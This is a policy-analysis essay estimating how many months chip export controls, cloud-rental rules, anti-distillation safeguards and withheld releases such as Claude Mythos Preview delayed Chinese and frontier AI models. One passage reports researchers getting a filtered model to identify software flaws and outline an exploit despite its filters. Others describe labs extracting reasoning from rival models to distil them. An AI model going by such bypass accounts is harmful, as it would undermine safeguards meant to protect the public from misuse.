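Estimates of how much computing power China rents abroad are rough because cloud companies don't publish their customer lists. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that computing power rented abroad makes up 23% of China's total in 2026 and could have reached 32% in 2027. About two thirds of the rented power comes from Southeast Asia. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could raise China's computing power by more than 60%. This figure describes what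 is possible rather than actual rentals.

If 23% of the total is rented, renting adds 30% to what China has at home, which is worth about 1.3 months. If it adds 60%, which is King's figure, it would be worth 2.3 months. Either figure could understate the benefit to the best Chinese developers, since they can rent newer chips than they can buy, already connected in large clusters. But some deals are small. Tan notes that INF Tech's 2,300 chips could adapt a frontier model but were far too few to train a new one.

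Smuggling and renting together raise China's compute from about 1.2 million to 2.4 million H100-equivalents. This gains China 3.3 months, or half that if the frontier is now moving twice as fast as before. The total is approximate because it combines smuggling up to the end of 2025 with a rental share for 2026.

Ending all foreign rentals might add less than 1.3 months of delay, because buyers switch from one workaround to another. When the United States restricted the H20 chip in April 2025, smuggling increased. Epoch cites a Financial Times report that more than $1 billion worth of AI chips entered China illegally over roughly the next three months. Tan warned in May 2026 that a ban covering only foreign data centres would encourage Chinese companies to rent in the United States instead.

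### Distillation

Epoch AI's guess that distillation makes a follower's computing power go several times further rests on weak evidence. DeepSeek used its R1 model to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The saving in pretraining compute was several-fold when judged by a science test and a hundredfold or more when judged by a maths test. Such a large difference suggests that a single test is a poor guide to the saving.

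Broader comparisons point to smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model, beat others of its size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one of the methods behind it. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, the model it learned from, and people who compared the two models' answers preferred GPT-5 only 56% of the time. These are savings in data and model size, which don't convert neatly into savings in computing power.

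Collecting enough text to distil a model is not very hard. About 4 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) are enough to distil R1, and the Chinese developer MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has also accused DeepSeek and Moonshot of distilling Claude. But a distilled model tends to do worse outside popular benchmarks, and much of a reasoning model's skill comes from its own trial and error, which the developer still has to pay for. American developers can also withhold their best models or try to block the copying.

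A threefold saving in compute is worth about five months, but Chinese developers would distil American models even if they could buy any chip they wanted. If distillation tripled their effective compute with or without the chip controls, it would shorten their lag by five months in both cases and leave the delay from the controls unchanged. Distillation counts as leakage, to be subtracted from the effect of the controls, only to the extent that the controls lead developers to distil more or to gain more from it. Both are plausible, because a company short of chips has more reason to copy and a company further behind has more to learn from the leader. The leakage is therefore probably above zero and well below five months.

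Induced innovation, the extra research that a shortage provokes, belongs in the account for the same reason, and again only the extra part counts.

### Chips that Beijing kept out

Part of China's chip shortage in 2026 was Beijing's own choice. By May, Washington had approved H200 sales to ten Chinese firms, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In early November, about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters. Several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

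Earlier reports describe the same policy. In July, Chinese officials told leading AI companies that they could buy limited numbers of H200s if they stated how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might stay below 200,000. The first deliveries came in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but that most had to stay outside the mainland. A company could presumably still use those chips remotely, so Beijing's limits may have reduced its computing power less than they seem to.

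Nvidia's accounts also show that few chips got through. The company sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the third quarter and has since stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). That would be about 89,000 chips at the roughly $27,000 Chinese buyers were reportedly paying for an H200.

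An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so the Hong Kong stockpile holds almost as much computing power as Epoch estimates smugglers had moved by the end of 2025. Adding it to the chips already in China by then would shorten the delay by a little over a month.

Whether the US caused that month of delay depends on the baseline. Allowing H200 sales made little difference compared with refusing all licences, because China kept most of the chips out. But US controls are probably partly responsible for the delay if the baseline is a world in which the US had never restricted chips. China limits H200 imports because it doesn't want to depend on American technology, and four years of changing US rules gave it good reason to worry. But it also wants to protect its own chipmakers from competition, and might have limited imports for that reason anyway.

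ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent want more chips. They have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

### Where the denied chips go

Slowing China doesn't directly slow the world frontier, because American models define it. If American developers get the chips that China would have bought, the frontier may even advance faster.

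IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) found only weak public evidence that selling H200s already in stock to China would deprive American buyers. Most of those buyers had moved on to newer chips, and worldwide sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025.

Making new H200s can reduce the supply of more advanced chips, because both need space on TSMC's production lines, high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging step that joins the memory to the processor. All three were oversubscribed in 2026. An H200 uses six stacks of memory and a B200 uses eight, so making 100,000 H200s could leave American buyers with 75,000 fewer B200s. Because the B200 is much faster, the United States would lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. This is an upper limit, as IFP acknowledges, because it assumes that memory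 makers can't increase their output at all.

Nvidia's behaviour supports the basic argument. In March 2026, while it waited for Beijing to approve imports, it reportedly moved production capacity from the H200 to Vera Rubin, its next generation of chips, to meet American demand.

The effect on the frontier is still small. IFP estimates that the January 2026 rule allows exports of at most about a million chips. If Nvidia had to make all of them from scratch, American buyers would lose up to 750,000 B200s, or about 15% of the computing power that IFP expected the United States to add during the year. If total American computing power was otherwise going to grow 3.3-fold, it would end the year about 10% lower. Refusing the sales would avoid that loss, which would set the American frontier back by at most half a month. The 250,000 H200s that Nvidia actually made for China in early 2026 would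 set it back by about four days.

The effect of all the controls since 2022 could be somewhat larger. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Suppose that without the controls they would have owned 25%, roughly China's old share of Nvidia's revenue, and that the world's total would have been the same. Everyone else would then have had 75% of that total instead of about 95%, and frontier models would have arrived a little over a month later. This too is probably an overestimate, because chipmakers would have had several years and a lot of Chinese money to expand production.

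The November 2026 rule on remote access may be moving rented chips in the same direction. Asian data centres that had planned to serve Chinese customers are looking for American ones, according to Stan (2026) in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers*. The hourly price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November.

This evidence is early and thin. It comes from the head of Liquid Compute, a start-up building an exchange for computing power, and he named no buyers or sellers. The price was still 58% higher than a year before, and new B300 orders were taking at least 26 weeks to arrive, so there is hardly a glut. Even if American developers took over all the computing power that China rents abroad, they would gain only about 6% more, or just over a week of progress, based on IFP's estimate that the United States has five times China's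 installed capacity.

### A weaker rival and the pressure to race

Export controls could also change how hard developers compete. A developer whose rivals are far behind is freer to spend more time on safety or to slow down. If China can't win a competition over scale, it may pursue a different goal.

Some evidence suggests that China has done so. In written testimony to a US House committee, Kyle Chan says that Chinese policymakers and companies are running "several different AI races" and care more about efficiency, adoption and physical uses of AI such as robots than about being first to general intelligence. He attributes this partly to a lack of computing power and capital, but also to Beijing's priorities, which might have been the same without the controls. He adds that some developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, talk about building general intelligence.

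There is less evidence that weakening China has made the Americans more willing to slow down. In September 2026, after almost four years of controls, Treasury Secretary Bessent was still citing China as the reason not to pause. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also closer to one another than to any Chinese developer, so most of the commercial pressure on them would remain if China fell further behind.

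The opposite worry is that controls will convince both governments they are in a race. Tan argues that restricting cloud access could lead Beijing to speed up its effort to make its own chips. Epoch AI sees signs in China's latest Five-Year Plan that the government is becoming more interested in general intelligence. When Washington extended its controls to subsidiaries of restricted Chinese companies in 2025, Beijing responded by limiting rare earth exports.

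Reactions to the controls don't necessarily speed up AI. Rare earth limits could slow the industry, and a Chinese chip programme would take years to affect the frontier. American developers sped up after 2022, but the success of ChatGPT is enough to explain much of that. The evidence doesn't show whether the controls have sped up or slowed the race overall, and I would not estimate the effect in months.

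That leaves the movement of chips as the only effect on the world frontier whose direction is reasonably clear. Based on that effect alone, the controls brought the frontier forward by between zero and one month, more likely by a few days or weeks than by the full month. Even this may be slightly too high, since Chinese developers with fewer chips also publish fewer methods for American companies to copy. If China would have taken the lead without the controls, as Gregory Allen of CSIS thinks possible, the controls instead delayed the world frontier by roughly the length of the lead China would have had.

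## Late Chinese releases in 2026 and how to divide them among causes

Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 and missed the date. Moonshot may need twice as long as usual for its next flagship. People familiar with the companies' plans blame two American measures, a new rule on rented chips and stronger defences against distillation. So far the reports support a delay of about a month for GLM-5.5, and the larger delays are still forecasts. The chip rule came too late to cause most of the GLM-5.5 delay.

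### What the November rule requires

The rule in force since 19 November requires licences for supplying chips to data centres that rent out a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, but it doesn't restrict the rental contracts themselves. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s or 330 B200s. Tencent's deal to use 15,000 B200s in Japan is about 45 times that threshold.

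The rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), also covers chips a data centre already has. If the centre later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence. Centres that were already doing so "face future export restrictions" if they miss the February deadline.

Morrison Foerster says the threshold applies across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance work between them, so splitting a big order between such sites doesn't avoid it. A Chinese company could presumably still rent from several unconnected sites, each below the threshold. That would suit small experiments much better than one large training run.

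Officials will review applications case by case, so the effect depends on how many licences they grant. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what people see. It also seems to let Chinese companies rent chips inside the United States, since those chips are not exported. A separate provision requires a licence for any sale of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer has an American headquarters or parent and the seller reports the sale.

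### What Reuters reported

On 26 November, Reuters published the first detailed account of delays at Z.ai and Moonshot, which The Business Times in Singapore ran as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Two people said Z.ai had meant to release GLM-5.5 that month. One of them said safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same person said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

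Moonshot usually takes about six months between major releases. According to Reuters' sources, it expects the gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses its overseas computing power entirely. Its last flagship, Kimi K3, came out in July 2026, so in that case K4 would arrive around mid-2027 rather than early 2027. Moonshot is unusually exposed to such a loss because it trains its models on rented chips abroad. KIberblick cites a report in The Information that overseas Nvidia chips were crucial to K3.

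The chip rule can hardly explain why GLM-5.5 missed its November date. The US government released the rule in the middle of that month, and data centres with Chinese customers still had three months to get licences. A model due in November should have been nearly finished by then. Some later coverage, such as EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg programme, attributes Z.ai's delay to "the latest restrictions". Reuters reported only that those restrictions could lengthen an existing delay.

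### Safeguards and the next-best teacher

American developers can make distillation harder by blocking suspicious accounts and by hiding the reasoning a model produces before it answers. An imitator learns more from that reasoning than from the answer alone. In September, OpenAI said that users linked to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning, and Anthropic tied more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to the company, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*. If each exchange averaged 1,000 tokens, the exchanges would total 23 billion tokens, several times the roughly 4 billion needed to distil DeepSeek's R1.

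A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed its work, and that it had begun to distil Google's and Meta's models instead. How much the safeguards delay Moonshot therefore depends on how much worse those models are for distillation than the ones it used before. If distilling Google's latest model works almost as well as distilling Claude, the safeguards at OpenAI and Anthropic delay Moonshot by little more than the time it takes to switch. The delay would be much longer if Google and Meta adopted equally good safeguards. The rival bound applies here too, since one company's restraint achieves little while a close competitor carries on as before.

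### What Tencent and Alibaba told investors

Both companies held earnings calls within days of the rule's release. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train. "It sets everyone back in China," Lau said. TMTPost's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026) reports a more cautious statement, that the next version *may* take longer because both rented and self-built computing power are constrained. Lau did not say how many months longer.

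Tencent's past release pace gives a baseline for checking his forecast. The company had released a major version of Hunyuan every two months on average in 2026, according to iFeng's *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间* (2026). The latest, Hy4, seems to have come out shortly before the call, so at that pace the next would be due around January 2027. A release in April would be about three months late.

Tencent expected no effect on its cloud business, which mostly runs finished models for customers. Its strategy chief, James Mitchell, said a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips could do that work. But after the call, the technology columnist 卫夕指北 (2026) noted in *小微日活3000万* that Tencent had got out of some prepaid contracts for computing power. Those exits are better evidence of an immediate effect than a forecast is, though they don't show how much capacity Tencent gave up.

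Alibaba said almost the reverse. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said cloud growth could slow to between 30% and 45%, but that it was "too early at this stage" to know what the rule would do to its Qwen models. Ganglani puts the latest quarter's growth in AI and cloud revenue at 53%. Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026) reports that Alibaba may also cut its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. The two companies may differ because Alibaba sells computing power to AI labs that train their own models, and the shortage of advanced chips hurts training most.

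TechNode's *Alibaba uses its own chips to train next-generation Qwen model* (2026) reports that Alibaba is training its next Qwen model on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. Wu said these chips could already support very large training runs, but that doesn't mean Alibaba has enough of them. T-Head plans to start mass-producing a chip in the first quarter of 2027 with three times the computing performance, and to offer large clusters of it in the second quarter, according to a transcript in CFi.CN's *阿里巴巴电话会：正使用自研芯片训练下一代新模型* (2026). If T-Head keeps to that schedule, Alibaba's shortage could start to ease by mid-2027.

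### How much the reports prove

| Claim | Basis | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.5 was not out by 26 November | Anyone can check | Very strong |
| Z.ai had planned to release it in November | Two anonymous people | Fairly strong |
| The next Hunyuan will take longer | Named executive, to investors | Fairly strong on direction, none on size |
| Safeguards partly caused GLM-5.5's delay | One anonymous person | Moderate |
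| The chip rule could push GLM-5.5 into 2027 | One anonymous person's forecast | Weak |
| Moonshot's release interval could double | Anonymous forecast that assumes a total cut-off | Weak |

A missed release date doesn't show why a model is late. Z.ai's GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, while the company's existing model has 750 billion. Developers often run late the first time they train a model four times as large, so some of the delay might have happened without any American measures.

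Chinese companies also have a motive to blame the controls for late or disappointing models. Those that want a softer rule have until 19 January 2027 to submit comments on it. But complaining could backfire, because evidence that the rule hurts Chinese labs might please the officials who wrote it.

Lau's statement is more credible than most because he was admitting to investors that a product would be late, though they might forgive the delay more easily if they blamed the US government rather than Tencent. Wu's confidence in T-Head is more doubtful because Alibaba plans to list the subsidiary in Hong Kong and would benefit if investors thought its chips could replace Nvidia's.

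In the meantime, Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, built on the existing 750-billion-parameter model. The company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, much of the capability planned for GLM-5.5 may have arrived on time under a different name, and the delay in capability would be close to zero even though the product is late. If GLM-5.4 is only a stopgap, as Constantin calls it, the capability is late too. Independent tests of both models would show which is right, and until then Z.ai's own comparison is weak evidence.

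### Why a doubled interval is more than a six-month delay

If Moonshot's release interval doubled from six to 12 months, K4 would be six months late. The delay would keep growing after that if each model improved on the last by the same amount as before.

| Release | Every 6 months | Every 12 months | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K4 | January 2027 | July 2027 | 6 months |
| Its successor | July 2027 | July 2028 | 12 months |
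| The one after | January 2028 | July 2029 | 18 months |

K3 was 4.4 months behind the American frontier on Epoch's scores. If American developers make as much progress every six months as Moonshot makes with each new model, K4 would be about 10 months behind when it came out in July 2027, and its successor would be about 16 months behind.

A company that waits longer may take a bigger step, however. Let *k* be the size of each new step relative to an old one. Just after each release, the company has fallen behind its old path by a further

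months lost per release = new interval − *k* × old interval

With *k* = 1, Moonshot loses 12 − 6 = 6 months with each release. With *k* = 1.5, it loses 3 months. With *k* = 2, each release returns it to its old path, and only the capabilities it would have reached between releases arrive late. The value of *k* depends on how much computing power and research Moonshot can put into the longer interval.

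The method for converting chips into months can also be used to check how extreme the *k* = 1 case is. If effective compute at the frontier grows 12-fold a year, a six-month step requires about 3.5 times as much effective compute (the square root of 12). If a company needs a whole year for the same step, its effective compute is growing only 3.5-fold a year. Better methods alone might provide threefold growth, so Moonshot's interval would stay doubled only if the company got hardly any new computing power year after year.

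That could happen for a while if Moonshot did lose all its overseas chips, but it seems less likely to last. Reuters' sources say Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The rule covers European data centres too, but officials may grant some licences, and Chinese chip production should grow. If Moonshot's computing power fell once and then grew at the old rate, the delay would stay fixed instead of growing. For that delay to be six months, Moonshot would have to lose about 70% of its effective compute.

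Losing all rented chips would delay China as a whole by about 1.3 months. The delay forecast for Moonshot is much longer because Moonshot depends on rented chips far more than the average Chinese developer does.

Under the rival bound, a delay at Moonshot would set the Chinese frontier back by at most Moonshot's lead over the next Chinese developer. EconoTimes reports that Wei Sun, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, thinks DeepSeek may be better placed than Moonshot or Z.ai because it has designed its software and hardware for efficiency and has used Huawei chips for some training.

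### Splitting a delay between two causes

The chip rule and the safeguards probably do more damage together than separately. A lab that can't copy American models can use more chips to train its own by trial and error, and a lab that is short of chips can copy more, but a lab facing both limits has no easy substitute.

Suppose the two measures delay a model by the following amounts. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones:

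| Measures in force | Delay |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 months |
| Chip rule only | 2 months |
| Safeguards only | 1 month |
| Both | 6 months |

The chip rule's contribution can be measured by how much shorter the delay would be without it. The safeguards alone would cause a delay of one month, so removing the rule would save 6 − 1 = 5 months. The rule alone would cause a delay of two months, so removing the safeguards would save 6 − 2 = 4. Both answers are correct, but they add up to nine months when the model is only six months late. Three months of the delay occur only when both measures are in place, and this method counts those months once for each measure.

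The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids the double counting. It adds the causes one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

| Order | Chip rule adds | Safeguards add |
|---|---|---|
| Chip rule first | 2 | 4 |
| Safeguards first | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 3.5 | 2.5 |

The shares now add up to six months. With two causes, the method gives each its separate effect plus half of the extra three months. Shapley proved that only his method always meets four conditions: the shares add up to the total, causes that contribute equally get equal shares, a cause that never adds anything gets nothing, and shares of two separate totals can be added together.

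The first method is the right one for deciding whether to keep one of the measures. If the US government is considering repealing the chip rule and expects the safeguards to stay, the relevant number is five months. If OpenAI and Anthropic are considering dropping their safeguards while the rule stays in force, it is four months. If repealing the rule would also lead the companies to relax their safeguards, it is six months. The Shapley value of 3.5 months is wrong for all three decisions, because no decision would change the delay by that amount.

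The Shapley value is useful when a fixed total has to be divided, for instance in a table of how much each government and company has delayed AI. In such a table, the first method's figures would add up to more delay than occurred. A third method follows the order of events and credits each measure with the delay it added when it was introduced. If the safeguards came first, they added one month and the chip rule later added five. This describes what happened, but it makes a measure's credit depend on whether somebody else acted earlier.

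The Shapley value also depends on how one counts the causes. Suppose the safeguards work only if OpenAI and Anthropic both have them, because otherwise a Chinese lab copies whichever company lacks them. If we count the companies as two separate causes, the chip rule's share falls from 3.5 months to 3 and each company gets 1.5, even though the delay is the same. Removing one cause at a time would still credit the rule with five months, but would now credit each company with four, for a total of 13.

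Causes can also overlap, which produces the opposite problem. Suppose the US bans a chip that China's government would have kept out anyway, and either decision alone would delay Chinese models by one month. The two decisions together also cause a one-month delay. Removing only one would not shorten it, so the first method assigns zero to both governments. The Shapley value assigns half a month to each. Washington should use zero when it decides whether to lift the ban, but it would be odd to conclude that neither government contributed to the delay.

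Real evidence falls far short of what such a table needs, as GLM-5.5 shows. Only the combined delay can be observed, and even measuring that requires a guess about how late the model would have been anyway. The first slip, from November to the end of the year, is about a month, and the source attributes only part of it to the safeguards. The source expects the chip rule to cause a further slip into the first quarter of 2027, which would add up to three months. If both slips happen, crediting the whole second slip to the rule would show what the rule added once the safeguards were in place, but not what it would have done alone.

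### What would settle the size of the effect

Release dates over the next year will test these forecasts if independent evaluators also measure what the models can do. If Kimi K4 came out in July 2027 with the improvement Moonshot had planned for January, that would support the forecast of a six-month delay. If it came out in July with twice that improvement, the longer interval would have set Moonshot back much less.

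The lag averaged about six months in 2026 before the rule. The date when Chinese models reach a fixed capability level is a better measure, because the lag also changes when American developers speed up. scaling01 extended the earlier Chinese trend and projected that a Chinese model would match Claude Mythos Preview in March 2027, with a range from about January to June. If none has done so by September 2027, that would be good evidence that something slowed Chinese developers, but it would not distinguish the effect of the rule from that of the safeguards.

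Timing could help separate the causes. Existing rental arrangements can continue until 17 February, so delays before then should mostly have other causes, except where companies end their contracts early, as Tencent did. Delays that begin in the spring and are worst at companies that rented abroad would suggest that the rule caused them. The Bureau of Industry and Security could make this much easier to judge by publishing how many licences it grants and for how much computing power. If it approves most applications, a large slowdown would be hard to blame on the rule.

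Comparing Moonshot with Z.ai could also help. Both face the safeguards, but Z.ai has partly switched on its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips, while Moonshot relies on rented computing power. If the chip rule is the main cause of delay, Moonshot's releases should slip further than Z.ai's. With only two companies, a single failed training run could produce the same pattern, so researchers should also include Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, and record how much each company rented and distilled before November. A change in only one measure, such as Google adopting stronger safeguards while the chip rule stayed the same, would be even more informative.

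Researchers also need to know what replaces the rented chips. Sun says companies are watching how soon models trained on Chinese chips appear and how they compare with models trained on Nvidia's. Technical papers that state the chip type and hours used would help answer that. Smuggled chips could also replace some of the rented ones. A researcher on the same programme said smuggling seemed to have peaked between late 2024 and the middle of 2025, although smugglers may just have become better at hiding it. If the rule is causing a serious shortage, the price of banned chips inside China should rise well before any model comes out late.

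## Models that were finished but not released

A withheld release delays the use of a finished model, whereas chip rules delay models that developers haven't built yet. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it kept the model's general abilities from the public for about two months. The restriction probably delayed public access to the model's strongest hacking abilities by about four months, but it hardly slowed Anthropic's own research.

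### What the public loses and the developer keeps

Withholding a model prevents customers from using it and criminals from misusing it. It also prevents rival developers from studying its answers or training on them.

The developer's own staff lose very little when a model is withheld. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that employees began using an early version on 24 February, six weeks before the company announced the model. Technical staff estimated that it made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic estimated that it less than doubled the company's overall progress, because new ideas also need computing power for large tests.

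Withholding a model might speed up the next one, since the developer can use chips that would otherwise serve customers for research. But the developer also gives up revenue that could pay for more chips. Anthropic has not published the figures needed to tell which effect was larger.

Anthropic held back the first version of Mythos Preview from wide use by its own staff for 24 hours while it checked whether the model might damage the company's internal systems. It had never done such a check with an earlier model. This was the only part of the restriction that could have directly delayed the next model.

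### GPT-2, Claude and GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, in February 2019. It first published only a much smaller version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It then released larger versions in stages. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) counts 264 days from the announcement to the release of the full model.

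In August 2019, after about 190 days, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published their own copy of the full-size model. OpenAI's caution therefore delayed public access to a model of this kind by about six months, rather than almost nine.

Anthropic says it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. If Claude would otherwise have come out in May 2022, the public got its first chatbot of this quality about six months late. That estimate is probably too high, because Anthropic would have needed time to turn its first version into a product. Anthropic lost its lead by holding Claude back for another three and a half months after ChatGPT launched, but this didn't delay anyone's access to such a chatbot.

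OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about seven months of testing and adjustment. Microsoft had put it into the Bing search engine a month earlier. No competitor had a model as good, so no rival release shortened the delay. But the testing and adjustment made GPT-4 more useful as well as safer, and OpenAI would have done some of it anyway. Caution therefore accounts for less than seven months of the delay, though it is hard to say how much less.

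### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. The model could find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting.

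Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could fix such flaws. These were eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic points out that its safety policy did not require these restrictions, so it could have chosen a general release.

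On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model like this.

The public version, Fable 5, came with large restrictions. When its filters detect a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. So in June the public got most of what Mythos Preview could do, but not the hacking ability that had led Anthropic to restrict it. The distillation filter also meant rivals still could not easily copy the model.

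In October Anthropic widened access to the hacking ability through a three-level programme that security professionals can apply to join. Everyone else still has to use the filtered models.

### The order of 12 June

Three days after Fable 5 became public, the US government issued an order on foreign users that led Anthropic to switch off both new models for everyone. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

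Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days. The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 had gone without it for at least 14 days. The public could use a model of this class for only about three of the 85 days between 7 April and 1 July.

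The government acted after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its filters, and in one case to show how an attacker could exploit one. When Anthropic repeated the test, older models, including China's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried, even its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If Anthropic is right, attackers already had what the order was meant to deny them, so the order barely delayed misuse. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though it said government testers at CAISI had also found its safeguards extremely strong.

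Fable 5 came back with a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so the model is slightly less useful to the public than it was before it was withdrawn.

While Fable 5 was unavailable, users could switch to Opus 4.8 or another company's model. Vercel, a cloud company that resells access to models, told its customers it didn't know whether Fable 5 would return, according to devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public*.

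Rivals used the episode to advertise their own models. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes how Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and promoted it as a model any business could download and run on its own hardware. Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model a day later. The Japanese company Sakana advertised its new model as free of "the risk of export controls".

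Graylin and Rosenwasser call these releases responses to the order. The order may have influenced their timing and slogans, but competitive models take too long to train for it to be the reason they exist. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open models now handle about 61% of the traffic among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. The share was below 2% in late 2024, so most of the rise may have come before the order. They give no figures for the 19 days, and it is unclear how many customers left.

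Unlike the restriction in April, the order could have slowed Anthropic's research, because it barred foreign staff from using the models. If losing the models had halved the company's pace for 19 days, it would have lost nine and a half days of progress, which is a rough upper limit. The real loss must have been smaller, because Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview less than doubled its pace compared with having no AI at all, the order didn't apply to its American employees, and everyone still had Opus 4.8.

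The government's involvement may matter more for later models. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary 30-day security review before release. The review could delay each new frontier model by up to a month, or not at all if it runs alongside the developer's own tests. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the administration extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

### How long the Mythos restriction delayed its abilities

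The better starting date for the Fable 5 delay is 7 April, when Anthropic gave its partners a version that was finished enough to use. Counting from 24 February, when staff started using an early version, would make the wait three and a half months, but every developer tests its models before release.

Mythos Preview's general abilities reached the public 63 days later, with Fable 5. Anthropic reported that Fable 5 led on nearly every benchmark it tested, so competitors had probably not matched all of these abilities in the meantime. Competitors had matched some, which makes two months an upper limit on the delay.

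The delay is harder to measure for Mythos Preview's hacking ability, because Anthropic never released it to the public. Its length depends on when another company released a similar ability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, and Ars Technica's *GPT-5.5 matches heavily hyped Mythos Preview in new cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found it about as capable as Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 71.4% of expert-level hacking tasks and Mythos Preview on 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By this comparison, the delay lasted about 16 days.

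AISI tested an early version of Mythos Preview and later the version that Anthropic's partners were using. The later version broke all the way through a simulated company network in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI also reports that the later version completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measures this difference in months. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and fitted a straight line to progress since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

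The delay is better estimated at about four or five months than seven, because the nearest rival, OpenAI, was also ahead of the trend. The trend would reach Mythos Preview's level in early November, seven months after Anthropic's announcement. If OpenAI stayed three months ahead of the trend, it would reach that level in early August, four months after the announcement. If it was only two months ahead, it would take five months. These estimates assume that OpenAI keeps its position relative to the trend and releases what it builds. The second assumption is doubtful after what happened to GPT-5.6, so the true delay could be longer.

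| Ability | When the wait ended | Delay from 7 April |
|---|---|---|
| General abilities | Fable 5, 9 June | up to 2 months |
| Hacking, at the early version's level | GPT-5.5, late April | about half a month |
| The same, for defenders approved by OpenAI | GPT-5.5-Cyber, 7 May | 1 month |
| Hacking, at the April version's level | a rival three months ahead of trend, about August | about 4 months |

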